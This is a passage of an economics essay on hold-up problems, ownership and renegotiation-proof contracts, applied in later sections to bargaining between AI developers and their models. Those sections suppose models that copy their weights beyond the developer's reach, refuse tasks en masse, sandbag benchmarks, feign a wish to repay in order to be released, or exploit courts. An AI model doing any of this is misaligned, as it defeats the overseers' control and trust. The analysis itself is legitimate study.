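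Suppose instead that the supplier owns the machine, and that a second customer would pay 6 for an adapted unit and nothing for a plain one. If talks with the buyer fail, the supplier can now get 6 of the added 12 by selling to the second customer. The supplier and the buyer therefore bargain over only the other 6, and the supplier gets half of it. Adapting brings the supplier 6 + 3 = 9, which is more than the 8 it costs, so the supplier goes ahead. The buyer gains the remaining 3. The buyer still gets the component because it values it more, but the second customer's offer raises the price.

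Let λ be the fraction of the added value that the owner could realise without its partner. Schmitz (2013), in *Investments in physical capital, relationship-specificity, and the property rights approach*, gives the owner that fraction plus half of the rest:

owner's share = λ + ½(1 − λ) = ½(1 + λ).

In the example, λ is one half, so ownership raises the supplier's share from a half to three quarters. The supplier needs two thirds to cover its cost, so an outside offer of 4 would have been just enough.

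If nobody else wants the adapted unit, λ is zero and the owner's share stays at one half. Schmitz confirms in *Asymmetric Information and the Property Rights Approach* (2017) that ownership has no effect on investment in this case if both sides know what the owner could earn alone. If only the owner knows, ownership does affect investment, and the owner may even invest too much to get a better offer from a partner who fears a refusal. With that exception, ownership helps an investor least when its investment is worth most to a single partner, which is also when hold-up is the greatest threat.

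The result also depends on how the parties bargain. In some models, an outside offer affects the split only if it exceeds what a party would get anyway. The supplier's half of the full 22 is 11, so a rival offer of 6 would not change the split, and owning the machine would add nothing to the supplier's return. Roider (2003), in *Asset Ownership and Contractibility of Interaction*, accepts that the best choice of owner may depend on the bargaining game.

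### What the other side loses

The buyer may also be able to invest. Suppose that spending 5 on improving the machine would let the buyer add another 12 to the value of the deal, and that whoever controls the machine could get half of that 12 elsewhere. The supplier keeps its skill in adapting components.

| Owner of the machine | Supplier's return on adapting (cost 8) | Buyer's return on improving the machine (cost 5) | Who invests | Joint net gain |
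|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 9 | 3 | Supplier | 4 |
| Buyer | 6 | 9 | Buyer | 7 |
| Both, each with a veto | 6 | 6 | Buyer | 7 |

Giving the supplier the machine ends its underinvestment, but the buyer then stops investing, because every improvement it makes strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. Together they end up with 4 instead of 7. If improving the machine cost 10, the buyer would not improve it under any of these arrangements, and the supplier should own the machine. Grossman and Hart's general rule is that the party whose investment matters more should be the owner. In their account, a merger changes which side has reason to exploit the other but does not remove the temptation.

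Shared ownership with mutual vetoes can beat both alternatives. Schmitz finds that this requires the parties to invest in the asset itself, their investments to be about equally productive, and the asset to keep most of its value outside the relationship. When one party's investments are 70 per cent as productive as the other's, the asset has to keep more than about 68 per cent of its value.

Hart and Moore extend the theory to several people and treat ownership as only the power to exclude others from the asset. They imagine a chef who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, which is 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef does not need the skipper,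 who is easy to replace. He then expects half, which is 120, so he learns the cuisine. The tycoon invests nothing, but making him the owner is efficient because nobody can earn anything without him. If the skipper can also make a valuable investment, he and the chef both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht.

Owning things also gives the owner some authority over people. A firm that owns a workshop can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer of an independent workshop can only stop dealing with all of its workers. Workers who need the workshop therefore have reason to please whoever controls access to it. Hart and Moore add that without such assets it is unclear what a boss would have authority over, because "in the absence of slavery" buying a company does not give him direct control of its workers' skills.

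In *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998), the economist Bengt Holmström objected that this theory explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Taken literally, it implies that each asset should be owned separately, by whoever has most use for the incentive that ownership provides. In practice, firms own almost all the assets their employees use.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body became the standard example of a merger that ended a hold-up. Klein and colleagues accused Fisher of refusing to build its plants near General Motors' assembly plants, and Klein later added that Fisher used wasteful, labour-intensive methods because its contract price rose with its costs.

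The evidence supports neither claim. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) found that Fisher had not put its plants far from General Motors' own. *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020) reports that everyone now accepts this, including Klein, and that no evidence supports the charge of deliberate waste. The contract required modern and efficient methods, and the trade press of the time described Fisher as up to date. Brooks worked as Coase's research assistant on the case and so is not neutral, but the plants' locations are easy to check.

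General Motors had also owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, so in 1926 it bought only the remaining 40 per cent. In the meantime, the Fisher brothers had kept control through a voting trust, which limited what General Motors could do with its majority. The trust and the brothers' employment contracts were both to last five years.

Klein has since proposed two other hold-ups. In the first, in 1925, General Motors wanted a very large body plant in Flint, beside its Buick works, but the Fishers preferred to expand in Detroit, where they also served other carmakers. In the second, in 1922, General Motors asked for smaller plants next to its Chevrolet factories. Fisher had built six by 1924, and General Motors paid for three of these and leased them to Fisher. Klein argues that this let Fisher earn its usual mark-up on less capital of its own. Brooks replies that the contract did not say who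 should pay for such plants and that moving away from Detroit would have cost Fisher other business. He adds that General Motors was free to buy elsewhere if Fisher would not meet its orders. Coase called the 1925 quarrel "a normal business dispute".

Klein (2009) replies in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* that the threat used to hold up a partner differs from the way the hold-up is carried out. Fisher could threaten to build in the wrong place, win better terms, and then build in the right one. This is a fair reading of the theory, in which the parties always settle on the efficient outcome and only the price shows who had the stronger bargaining position. But this reading also makes hold-up very difficult to distinguish from ordinary hard bargaining, and Brooks wonders whether any fact could still disprove the story.

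Other explanations fit the record at least as well. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, concluded from documents of the period that General Motors mainly feared losing the Fisher brothers, whose knowledge it needed, and also had to settle how to finance new plants. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) also lists proposals from the literature that the merger helped the companies learn from each other and that it improved coordination of production and stocks. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, shows that an extended property rights model can reproduce the contracts, ownership and investment before and after the merger, with rising demand for closed cars as the trigger. This shows that Klein's explanation is possible, but not that it is more likely than the others.

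Coase also cited A. O. Smith of Milwaukee, a supplier that General Motors never needed to buy. It made car frames in a highly automated plant, where much of the equipment was specific to General Motors' cars, and shipped the heavy frames hundreds of miles to Michigan. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades. When Coase asked American businessmen about such risks in 1932, they told him that contracts could deal with them. For example, a customer could buy the specialised equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant.

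Freeland found that a hold-up did occur, but after the merger. Once the brothers were employees, they could threaten to leave together, and in 1934 William du Pont described one such threat as "almost a hold up". General Motors owned every plant and machine by then, but it could not own what the brothers knew. Klein had argued that a merger solves this problem because the relevant knowledge usually belongs to a large team, whose members would find it hard to leave all at once. But there were only six brothers, and they insisted on being treated as a unit, so it was not hard for them to coordinate a departure.

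### Insurance agents and their client lists

One disputed merger is not enough to show how much ownership matters in general. Grossman and Hart tested their theory on a whole industry, American insurance, where the asset is an agent's list of clients. If the agent owns the list, the insurer cannot approach those clients without his permission, and he can move them to a competitor. If the insurer owns the list, it can make the agent's work less valuable, for instance by giving less support to the products he sells.

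The theory predicts that agents will own the list where renewals are uncertain and depend on the agent's service. This is more often true of property and casualty insurance, which customers renew frequently, than of life insurance, which many people buy once for a long term. In the figures that Grossman and Hart collected, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance and about 12 per cent in life insurance. The same pattern appears within life insurance. About 46 per cent of agents said they frequently placed term policies, which need renewing, with companies that leave the list to the agent, and about 19 per cent said the same of whole-life policies.

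These are correlations, and another explanation already existed. Howard Marvel had argued in 1982 that insurers require agents to sell only their policies when the insurers' own advertising brings in the customers, so that agents cannot pass those customers to a cheaper company. Grossman and Hart reply that this does not explain why life insurance differs so much from property insurance. The data support their theory better than Fisher Body supports Klein's, but they only show who owns the lists and don't measure how much more anyone invests as a result.

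Later work looked at other industries. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, surveys studies of international trade and says their evidence suggests the theory is relevant, but lists important limitations. Roider notes that some studies support the theory even where the parties had also signed contracts about how much to trade. On this evidence, ownership is one of several protections, and firms do not always choose it when an investment is specific.

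### An asset that can act

The printing press, the yacht and the client list cannot use themselves, so their owners only have to keep other people out, for example by locking the press room. A developer that owns an AI agent must also be able to stop the agent from using itself, and legal title is not enough for this. The developer must control the chips and electricity the AI runs on, every copy of its *weights* (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and the accounts through which it acts.

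Suppose a developer and its model can earn 100 together. If they fail to agree, the developer can switch the model off and earn 80 with an older one, while the model earns nothing. Cooperating therefore adds 20, and splitting that evenly gives the developer 90 in total. Now suppose the model has copied itself to computers the developer cannot reach, where it could earn 80 alone, and the developer could earn nothing without it. Splitting the 20 evenly now gives the developer only 10. The developer has legal title to the model in both cases, but its share falls because it has lost control of the model. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this, since it gives the owner of a machine all the rights to it except those the owner has given away or others have "taken by force".

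The developer's spending on training makes its position worse, because training improves the weights and whoever controls them can use the improvement. The same was true of the buyer's spending on a machine that the supplier owned. In Schmitz's model, a party without control keeps ½(1 − λ) of what it adds to such an asset. As an AI comes to need people less, λ approaches one and the developer's share approaches zero.

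Legal ownership still gives the developer considerable protection as long as the AI depends on suppliers who obey courts and can refuse to serve it. If an escaped model had to rent chips from a cloud company and pay through a bank, a court order could cut it off from both. The order would bind the company and the bank, so it would work even if the AI did not respect the law.

A developer can lose bargaining power even if its AI never escapes. The Fisher brothers had leverage over General Motors without taking the factories, because the company depended on what they knew. Anthropic increasingly depends on its own models in the same way. Klein's reassurance that large teams cannot easily walk out together is weaker for AI, because thousands of copies of one model share the same weights and may refuse the same task without coordinating.

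In Hart and Moore's theory, an owner has authority because he can dismiss one worker and keep the others. An AI developer gains nothing by dismissing one copy of a model if the next would behave the same way, so it has to replace the whole model. This leaves it like a customer of an independent firm, who can only stop dealing with the firm altogether. But the developer can retrain a model to change its dispositions, which no employer can do with workers, and it can keep models from different sources so that one can replace another. Both measures work only if the developer can tell that a model is withholding effort.

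### The AI as the party held up

Human ownership also puts the AI system at the disadvantage that the theory predicts for any non-owner. Under current law an AI system is property, so it does not own its work, cannot sell it, and has no right to refuse. The owner has legal control of both the worker's skills and the tools, which is the case Hart and Moore set aside with the words "in the absence of slavery".

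In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this arrangement would waste much of what advanced AI could contribute. They consider systems with human-level intelligence and agency that are partly misaligned, meaning they sometimes pursue goals people do not want. Such a system would have its own uses for whatever it earned. If its owner takes everything it produces, the system has reason to do no more work than it must.

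Suppose an AI takes the supplier's place in the running example and can give up computing time it values at 8 to make a discovery worth 12. A supplier facing hold-up would get 6, because it could refuse to sell. The hold-up model assumes that an investor keeps its property if bargaining fails. An AI whose owner can read the discovery off its records has no such protection and gets nothing.

Salib and Goldstein describe three further losses. Unfree workers have little reason to invent, since the owner gets the invention. They cannot move to where their work is worth most; OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. They also cannot make binding contracts or be held liable for harm they cause. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property rights, the right to make contracts, and basic protection against coercion and injury. *AI Rights for Human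 Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes a separate case for AI rights as a way to prevent violent conflict.

Their evidence comes from the history of human labour. They cite a study by Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, which found that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. They also cite the economist János Kornai's finding that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. After Soviet collectivisation, they report, the roughly 3 per cent of sown land still in private hands produced 40 to 60 per cent of the country's food.

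Of the three comparisons, serfdom is the closest match, because serfs were legally bound and the same country can be compared before and after. East German energy workers earned wages and worked with different equipment under central planning, so the gap between them and West Germans reflects much more than a lack of freedom. The figure for private plots is output per hectare. Families put many hours into small areas and grew vegetables or raised animals, which yield more on the same land than grain, so the figure doesn't measure how much harder a person works for himself.

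More fundamentally, work tired the serf, and he had a family and a life of his own to spend his strength on, which the landlord could not change. An AI gives something up by working only if it has other goals that the work displaces. If it places no value on the computing time, the 8 in the example falls to zero, and the AI makes the discovery without any reward. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on their assumption that advanced AIs will be misaligned. As evidence, they cite present systems, which sometimes hide their abilities or resist being switched off. These incidents show that some systems act on goals their developers did not intend, but not how much work those systems withhold or that wages would make them work better.

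An owner might also try to force its AI to put in the effort. Salib and Goldstein reply that punishment and surveillance are harder and more expensive to apply to AIs than to people, that AI companies would have poor incentives in applying them, and that an owner cannot use force to find out where an AI's work would be worth most. The claim about surveillance is open to doubt, because a developer can record everything a model writes, run it many times on the same task and compare the results, none of which a landlord could do. The difficulty is in judging work the developer does not understand, which gets harder as models improve. The point about finding the most valuable work is stronger, although a company could put a price on its models' time without paying the models.

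Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would leave people with a smaller share of resources. In their illustration, AIs end up consuming half of all resources, but people are still better off once faster growth has made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If free AIs raised the growth rate by one percentage point, people would break even after about 70 years, or after about 14 years if the increase were five points. Until then, people would have less than under ownership. Nobody has measured how much freeing AIs would raise growth.

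Owners might not free their AIs even if doing so would greatly increase total output. If an unfree AI produces 100 and its owner keeps it all, while a free one would produce 180 and pay a third to its developer, total output rises by 80 but the developer's income falls from 100 to 60. Salib and Goldstein observe the same of slaveholders and landlords, who often grew rich from systems that made everyone else poorer and fought to keep those systems. Developers are therefore unlikely to offer such rights voluntarily, and a legislature would probably have to impose them.

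### Recovering the cost of training

If a legislature let AI models keep their wages and choose their employers after developers had paid to train them, the developers would face a literal hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends 8 training a model that can earn 12, and then such a law passes. If the model's skills are worth the same to every employer, it can demand the full 12 from any of them, and the company recovers nothing. Employers of people face a milder version of this problem when they pay for training that a worker can take to a competitor, but they have not paid for the worker's entire ability to work.

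Developers who saw such a law coming would train fewer models or try to earn back their money before it took effect. If lawmakers announced the terms in advance and applied them only to models not yet trained, the hold-up would become an ordinary cost that developers could weigh before investing, though developers would still need some way of being paid.

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the developer a share of its creation's earnings. In the example, the model cost 8 and earns 12, so the share would have to be at least two thirds to recover the cost. It would have to be larger to also cover experiments and failed models. Final training runs use only a small part of research compute, so a share that covered only the final run would leave most of the spending unrecovered.

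A large share for the developer, however, brings back the problem that rights were meant to solve. If the AI keeps a third of what it adds, it will make an effort only when the effort returns at least three times its cost. A fixed debt would discourage effort less, because the AI would keep everything it earned beyond the debt. But the developer would lose money on any model that earned too little to repay it.

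The developer's share also has to survive later bargaining. Hart and Moore distinguish between control of an asset and a claim on its profits, and a developer with a share would have only the claim. They doubt that agreements to share profits do much good when one party can threaten not to trade. An AI with the right to refuse work could threaten to earn nothing unless the developer's share falls from two thirds to one third. The developer has already spent the 8, so it would do better to accept 4 than to insist on 8 and receive nothing. The threat would be less effective if the state collected the share like a tax and the developer had no power to reduce it, provided the AI still wanted to work at that rate.

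In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive proposes that developers should instead train AIs that want to pay them back. If AIs can demand wages, a company recovers its costs only from those that choose to give it some of their wages, and Guive expects only aligned AIs to do so. Property rights would then give every developer a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. This is a side benefit in the essay, which mainly argues that AIs with property would have reason to protect everyone's property.

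Companies do have an incentive to build models that want to repay them, but it is narrower than Guive suggests, because a company would profit from a model that repaid its maker faithfully and cared nothing for anyone else. The company would also need to know before release that the model's wish to repay was genuine. This would be hard to establish, since a model that wanted to be released would have reason to pretend. The company might discover the pretense only when the payments stopped, when it could no longer recover the cost of training.

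Guive notes that Salib and Goldstein take the degree of alignment as given, while he expects developers to improve it. The two proposals are hard to combine. If a developer can reliably train an AI to want to repay 8, it can probably also train one to work well without wages, which makes the argument from wasted effort much weaker. If the developer cannot train an AI this reliably, the AI may well have goals of its own that wages would help it pursue, but the developer then has to rely on the law, or on the AI's continued need for chips and customers, to collect its share.

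## Contracts that survive renegotiation

A developer with a claim on its model's earnings can lose most of that claim if the model later renegotiates. Any contract carries this risk if the parties can rewrite it after the investment, even if a court enforces every word. How well a contract survives renegotiation depends mainly on whether the investment benefits the investor or the partner.

### Three contracts at a price of 15

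In the running example, the supplier can spend 8 to adapt a unit for its only possible buyer, which raises the unit's value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer names the price. A court can see whether the supplier delivered a unit and whether the buyer paid, but not whether the supplier adapted the unit. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) work out what should happen with these numbers under three contracts that set a price of 15.

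Under a fixed price, the buyer pays 15 for the unit whether or not the supplier adapts it. Adapting costs the supplier 8, so it would earn 7 by adapting the unit and 15 by leaving it alone. The supplier therefore wouldn't adapt it, and the buyer refuses to sign because it would be paying 15 for something worth 10.

An *option contract* gives one party the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. Suppose the buyer may buy at 15, and no sale can ever take place if it declines. The buyer would gain 7 on an adapted unit and lose 5 on a plain one, so it will buy only an adapted unit. The supplier adapts because it earns 7 if it does and nothing otherwise. The court never has to inspect the unit, because the buyer's choice already depends on whether the supplier adapted it.

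The terms must also suit the buyer. Without a contract, it would get a plain unit worth 10 almost free, but under the option it keeps only 7. The supplier could pay the buyer 4 at signing, leaving the supplier with 3 and the buyer with 11. An option price of 11 would have the same effect without the extra payment.

The option fails if the buyer can let it lapse and make a new offer. After the supplier has spent 8, the buyer can offer 1, just as it could with no contract. The supplier would accept and lose 7 overall, so it does not adapt. The table treats the buyer's lowest offer as zero.

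| Contract | Supplier's profit if it adapts | Supplier's profit if it does not | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 | No |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 | No, and the buyer refuses to sign |
| Option at 15, no other sale possible | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Option at 15, buyer may make a new offer | −8 | 0 | No |

The ban on other sales is hard to maintain because, once the option lapses, both sides would rather trade than waste a unit worth 22. Economists call a contract *renegotiation-proof* if the parties will never both want to change it, and the option with the ban fails that test. People in laboratory experiments don't always exploit the loophole, but a buyer who cares only about money would.

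### Investments that lower the investor's own costs

Suppose instead that the unit is worth 22 to the buyer in any case and costs the supplier 12 to make. The supplier could buy a tool for 5 that would cut the production cost to 4. This is a *selfish* investment, because it raises the investor's own payoff from trade. Adapting the unit was a *cooperative* investment, which raises the partner's payoff.

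Without a contract, a buyer who names the price pays just enough to cover the production cost, which is 12 without the tool and 4 with it. The buyer captures the whole saving, so the supplier does not buy the tool. If a contract gives the supplier the right to deliver a unit for 15, the supplier earns 3 without the tool and 11 with it, and the extra 8 more than covers the tool's cost of 5. The buyer would like to renegotiate the price, but the supplier has no reason to agree, since it can deliver the unit and collect 15.

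In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) prove that options of this kind can bring about both the right investment and the right trade. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on whether it does, so a court only has to verify delivery.

A contract can still reward investment too much or too little if nobody knows how much the buyer will need. Suppose a tool would save the supplier 1 on every unit it makes, and the buyer is equally likely to need 40 units or 100. The tool would save 70 on average, but with no contract and an even split of the gains, the supplier would get only 35.

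Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, show that a simple contract for the right quantity can correct this. Suppose the two sign for 70 units, and a court will order exactly what the contract requires, a remedy called *specific performance*. If the buyer needs 100 units, the supplier keeps the full saving on 70 and half of the saving on the other 30, for a total of 85 out of the 100 the tool saves. If the buyer needs only 40, the supplier could insist on delivering 70, so the buyer has to pay it to make fewer. The tool then adds 55 to the supplier's income, although it saves only 40. The supplier's average gain is therefore 70, which equals the tool's average saving.

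Edlin and Reichelstein call the shortfall a "holdup tax" and the excess a "breach subsidy". Under specific performance, the same quantity balances them however the two sides split the gains, as long as the split is constant. This is a considerable advantage because economists cannot predict bargaining power.

Courts more often award *expectation damages*. The buyer may then cancel part of the order if it pays the supplier what the supplier would have earned. This rewards the supplier more when demand is low, so in the example the contract should cover 60 units instead of 70. The court also has more to do, because it must estimate the supplier's costs. If both sides invest, damages generally cannot give both the right incentive, because only the victim of a breach collects the subsidy. Specific performance can give both the right incentive if each investment saves or adds about the same amount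 on every unit.

### Investments that benefit the partner

Cooperative investment is much harder to protect. In the earlier example of the adapted unit, if the two sides split any gains evenly, adapting without a contract brings the supplier 6, half of the added 12. The contract that protected the cost-saving tool entitles the supplier to deliver any unit for 15. The supplier receives 15 whether or not it adapts, so adapting brings it nothing, and the contract is worse here than having none.

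Che and Hausch proved a general version of this in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999). If the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, "contracting has no value", and they might as well bargain later. Schmitz explains that a contract protects an investor by improving what it would get if talks failed, but the supplier's effort on the unit improves only what the buyer would get. The best fallback is therefore no trade, which the supplier already has without a contract.

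In his survey *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) considers a researcher who may invent something useful to one customer. Neither can describe the invention in advance, but they can agree that the researcher will later present a technique and that the customer will either buy it at a set price or pay nothing. If both could commit not to renegotiate, this contract would work at any price up to the invention's full value.

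Suppose the customer and the researcher can renegotiate and split the gains evenly. The invention is worth 100 and the contract price is 80. The customer can refuse to buy at that price, as though the researcher had found nothing useful, and then buy the invention for 50. A court cannot tell this refusal from an honest one. Tirole shows that even a cleverer contract cannot secure the researcher more than half of the value, which the researcher would get by bargaining without a contract.

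The result depends on how the parties bargain. Schmitz notes that if the bargaining procedure gives one side the whole gain from renegotiation, a contract can still produce the right cooperative investment, as long as only one party invests or they invest in turn. A reliable signal of the investment can also help. In *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, Edlin and Hermalin find that an option works when the investment improves the investor's own bargaining position by more than the partner can extract. Otherwise the parties need a signal of what the investor did, and if that signal is noisy, the best contract has terms so harsh that courts might refuse to enforce them.

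### Training an AI as a cooperative investment

Suppose a developer and a future AI agree that the AI will perform a task for 15, using computing time the AI values at 12. If the developer pays for more training, and this reduces the computing time needed to an amount the AI values at 4, the AI keeps the saving of 8 and the developer still pays 15. This is the case of the cost-saving tool with the roles reversed, because the developer has bought the tool, here the training, and the AI holds it.

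Training may instead improve the quality of the work, but the developer benefits only if the AI chooses to use its new ability. An AI that withholds effort can behave as if the training had failed, just as Tirole's customer behaves as if the researcher had invented nothing. A benchmark score could serve as the signal that Edlin and Hermalin require, but an AI that can hide its abilities can score badly on purpose.

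Spending on data centres is more often selfish. A company that finds a way to run its chips on half the electricity lowers its own cost of supplying computing power. A contract to supply an AI with computing at a fixed hourly price would let the company keep that saving. Most spending on AI is therefore a mixture of the two kinds, which the economists Göller and Stremitzer call hybrid investment. The training that makes an AI capable is mainly cooperative, the kind of investment that contracts open to renegotiation help least.

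A developer has one advantage over the supplier because it can keep training while it bargains. Che and Sákovics (2019) find in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question* that contracts can then support even purely cooperative investment. If the partner expects an investor that has held back today to catch up tomorrow, it offers worse terms today, which makes holding back less attractive. The main danger is then that the investor prefers to leave without a deal. A contract can prevent this by making the two parties' combined outcome bad if talks collapse, no matter which of them bears the loss.

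This works only if talks are unlikely to break down by accident. It is also an uncomfortable remedy to use with a powerful AI, because it deliberately makes failure worse. The developer would need some assurance that the AI would bear its share of the loss.

### Controlling how the parties renegotiate

A contract might also set the rules for any later bargaining. *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) accepts that the parties can always renegotiate, but lets the contract fix what happens if talks fail and give one side all the bargaining power. The paper shows that fairly ordinary clauses can do both. A specific-performance clause sets the fallback, and a penalty for delay or a deposit refundable without interest shifts the bargaining power.

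In the running example, the buyer could deposit 1,000 with a bank that returns it without interest once the two agree on a price. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, each week of haggling costs the buyer about 1 and the supplier nothing. The buyer does best to give in at once, so the supplier can charge close to 22. Adapting then adds almost 12 to the supplier's income at a cost of 8, so the supplier adapts. To make the deal worthwhile for the buyer, the supplier could pay the buyer 11 at signing, leaving the supplier with about 3.

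Schmitz doubts that such rules would hold. A take-it-or-leave-it offer works only if refusing it ends the negotiation, but once the buyer has refused, both sides would gain by negotiating again. If they could commit to walking away at that point, they could also have committed to the simple option at 15 with no other sale.

Edlin and Reichelstein add that courts often refuse to enforce large penalties and would not stop two willing parties from trading more than a judgment requires. A buyer who sees even a small chance of a better deal after refusing will hold out for part of the gain. These are strong objections to the version in which one side makes a final offer. They apply less to the deposit, which charges the buyer for every week of continued talks instead of forbidding them, but the two parties can still agree to release the money early.

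Courts could in principle refuse to recognise any later deal that the original contract forbids. Tirole presents the arguments as a dialogue between two theorists. One argues that a court has no reason to block a trade that benefits both sides, and could not tell a forbidden trade from a new one that nobody had foreseen. The other replies that courts send people to prison even though nobody gains from it after the crime, because courts care about their reputation for enforcing rules. This reply shows that a ban is possible, but the parties could still hide the forbidden deal in a chain of transactions with other companies.

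The parties could give an outsider a financial interest in keeping the contract as it is. Suppose the contract awards a charity 20 if the unit changes hands at any price other than 15. If the buyer let the option lapse and then got the unit for nothing, it would keep 22 − 20 = 2, but using the option brings it 7. The buyer therefore uses the option, and the supplier can safely adapt the unit.

This contract is weak because the charity receives nothing if everyone keeps to it. The buyer could let the option lapse and offer the charity 1 to waive its claim, and then all three would gain from a sale at a low price. The third party therefore has to be unable to make such a bargain, as thousands of scattered claimants would be, since none of them can waive the others' rights. In Tirole's research example, adding third parties to the contract does not raise the share it can secure for the researcher.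 He also cites work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showing that people who have the same information collude more easily, and contracts that use one party to check another rely on that shared information.

### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

These remedies are needed only if the parties cannot write a better contract at the start. Economists usually explain gaps in contracts by saying that nobody can describe every future situation in advance. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this explanation in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*.

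In Tirole's summary of their argument, people in the standard models decide how much to invest by working out what they can expect to earn, so they must know the possible payoffs even if they cannot describe the events that lead to them. A drug company may not know which of a hundred compounds will work, but it can number them from 1 to 100 and write a contract that lets the laboratory fill in the description later. The parties can then use their own later choices and reports to establish facts that a court cannot see. In one scheme that Schmitz describes, both parties report the cost and value of the good, and no trade takes place if the reports differ, so neither gains by lying if it expects the other to tell the truth.

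Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe the future in a contract do as well as parties who can. A contract without those descriptions cannot distinguish two situations in which everyone has the same preferences about what to do next. This does no harm if the parties don't need to insure each other against one of the two situations, and if learning which one occurred would reveal nothing about how much anyone had invested. Most models of incomplete contracts meet these conditions.

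Schemes like these usually threaten an outcome that is bad for both sides, such as no trade, and the parties would renegotiate if it came about. The economist Ilya Segal modeled this weakness. In his model, a buyer and a seller know that one of many possible goods will turn out to be right, while the others will be useless or needlessly expensive. A contract gives them the right incentives if they can rule out renegotiation. Otherwise, even the best contract is hardly better than none when there are many goods. Hart and Moore reached the same conclusion with a simpler example in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), their reply to Maskin and Tirole.

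Segal's result is more damaging than Che and Hausch's in one respect, because it applies to selfish investments. The supplier with the cost-saving tool was safe because it knew when it signed what it would have to deliver. A company that now promises services to a future superintelligence, or expects services from one, cannot specify what those services will be.

Maskin and Tirole show that if both parties dislike risk and certain further conditions hold, neither renegotiation nor an inability to describe the future reduces what a contract can achieve. The dispute is therefore largely about which conditions are realistic. Both sides assume that the parties can calculate their possible payoffs, which is the most doubtful assumption for AI. A developer that does not know what its AI will want cannot list the AI's possible payoffs, even using numbers in place of descriptions.

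### Coal contracts and car parts

The best-known field evidence on contract length comes from the economist Paul Joskow's 1980s study of contracts between American electricity companies and their coal suppliers. Some power stations stand beside a mine, which leaves both owners with few alternatives, while others can buy from many mines. Joskow found that the two sides signed longer contracts where their investments were more specific to each other, as one would expect if companies use contracts to delay renegotiation.

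The study supports the view that contracts can substitute for a merger, but it measured how long contracts lasted, not how much either side invested because of them. Itoh and Morita (2011) point out in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* that the investments were also tied to a site and did not recur. Much of a mine owner's spending lowers its own cost of supplying coal, which is the kind of investment a contract can, in theory, protect.

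Car parts are closer to the cooperative case. Itoh and Morita describe Japanese suppliers that design parts to suit one carmaker. In a study they cite, 30.6 per cent of these suppliers' capital equipment was of no use to anyone else. Yet the formal contracts between the suppliers and carmakers do not fix prices, which the two sides negotiate regularly. The United States Air Force, by contrast, uses formal price contracts with defence companies that repeatedly make specialised investments. Cooperative investment is therefore sometimes accompanied by price contracts, although the theory of one-off deals would suggest otherwise.

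Itoh and Morita attribute the difference to how an investment changes the product's value to other customers. Suppose another customer would pay 12 for a plain unit but only 9 for an adapted one, because someone would have to undo the changes. To repay the supplier for adapting the unit, the buyer informally promises 12 + 8 = 20. Once the supplier has adapted it, the buyer could break the promise and pay 9, saving 11. If a contract fixes the price at 12 and only the bonus of 8 is left to the promise, breaking the promise saves 8. A buyer who wants further business may keep the promise when breaking it would save 8, but not when it would save 11.

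A price contract does not help in this way if adapting the unit raises its value elsewhere. Training usually makes an AI more valuable to other users, and to itself if it can act alone, so it is the unfavourable case in Itoh and Morita's distinction.

### Renegotiation and breach

Every contract so far has relied on a court. The one that worked best gave the supplier with the cost-saving tool the right to deliver a unit for 15. It is renegotiation-proof because the two sides will never both want to change it. But the buyer could still keep the delivered unit without paying, which is a *breach*. Unlike renegotiation, a breach doesn't require both parties' consent, so the contract can't prevent it unless someone can make the buyer pay.

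An AI that owes 15 and considers only its own gain will pay if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds 15. A penalty of 60 is enough if the chance is above 25 per cent. If a more capable AI can reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 300. Courts may reject so large a penalty as punitive, and the AI may own less than 300 in seizable assets. Tirole lists limited wealth among the reasons contracts achieve less in practice than in theory.

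A court is still the obvious choice to enforce a contract against a superintelligence, but it has power over the AI only while the AI depends on companies that obey the law. Even then, the court may fail. Tirole observes that judges may lack the background to understand a case, may not work hard enough at it and may collude with one of the parties. A superintelligence could exploit each of these weaknesses, for instance by drafting terms whose consequences no human judge would notice.

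States could threaten to shut down or destroy the data centres the AI runs on. That might deter an attack on humanity, but it is a poor way to collect a debt. Suppose a shutdown would cost people 50 and the AI owes them 15. The AI could offer to pay 1 if they leave the data centres running, and they would be better off accepting. The two sides can renegotiate the punishment, for the same reason that the buyer and supplier would not let a unit worth 22 go to waste.

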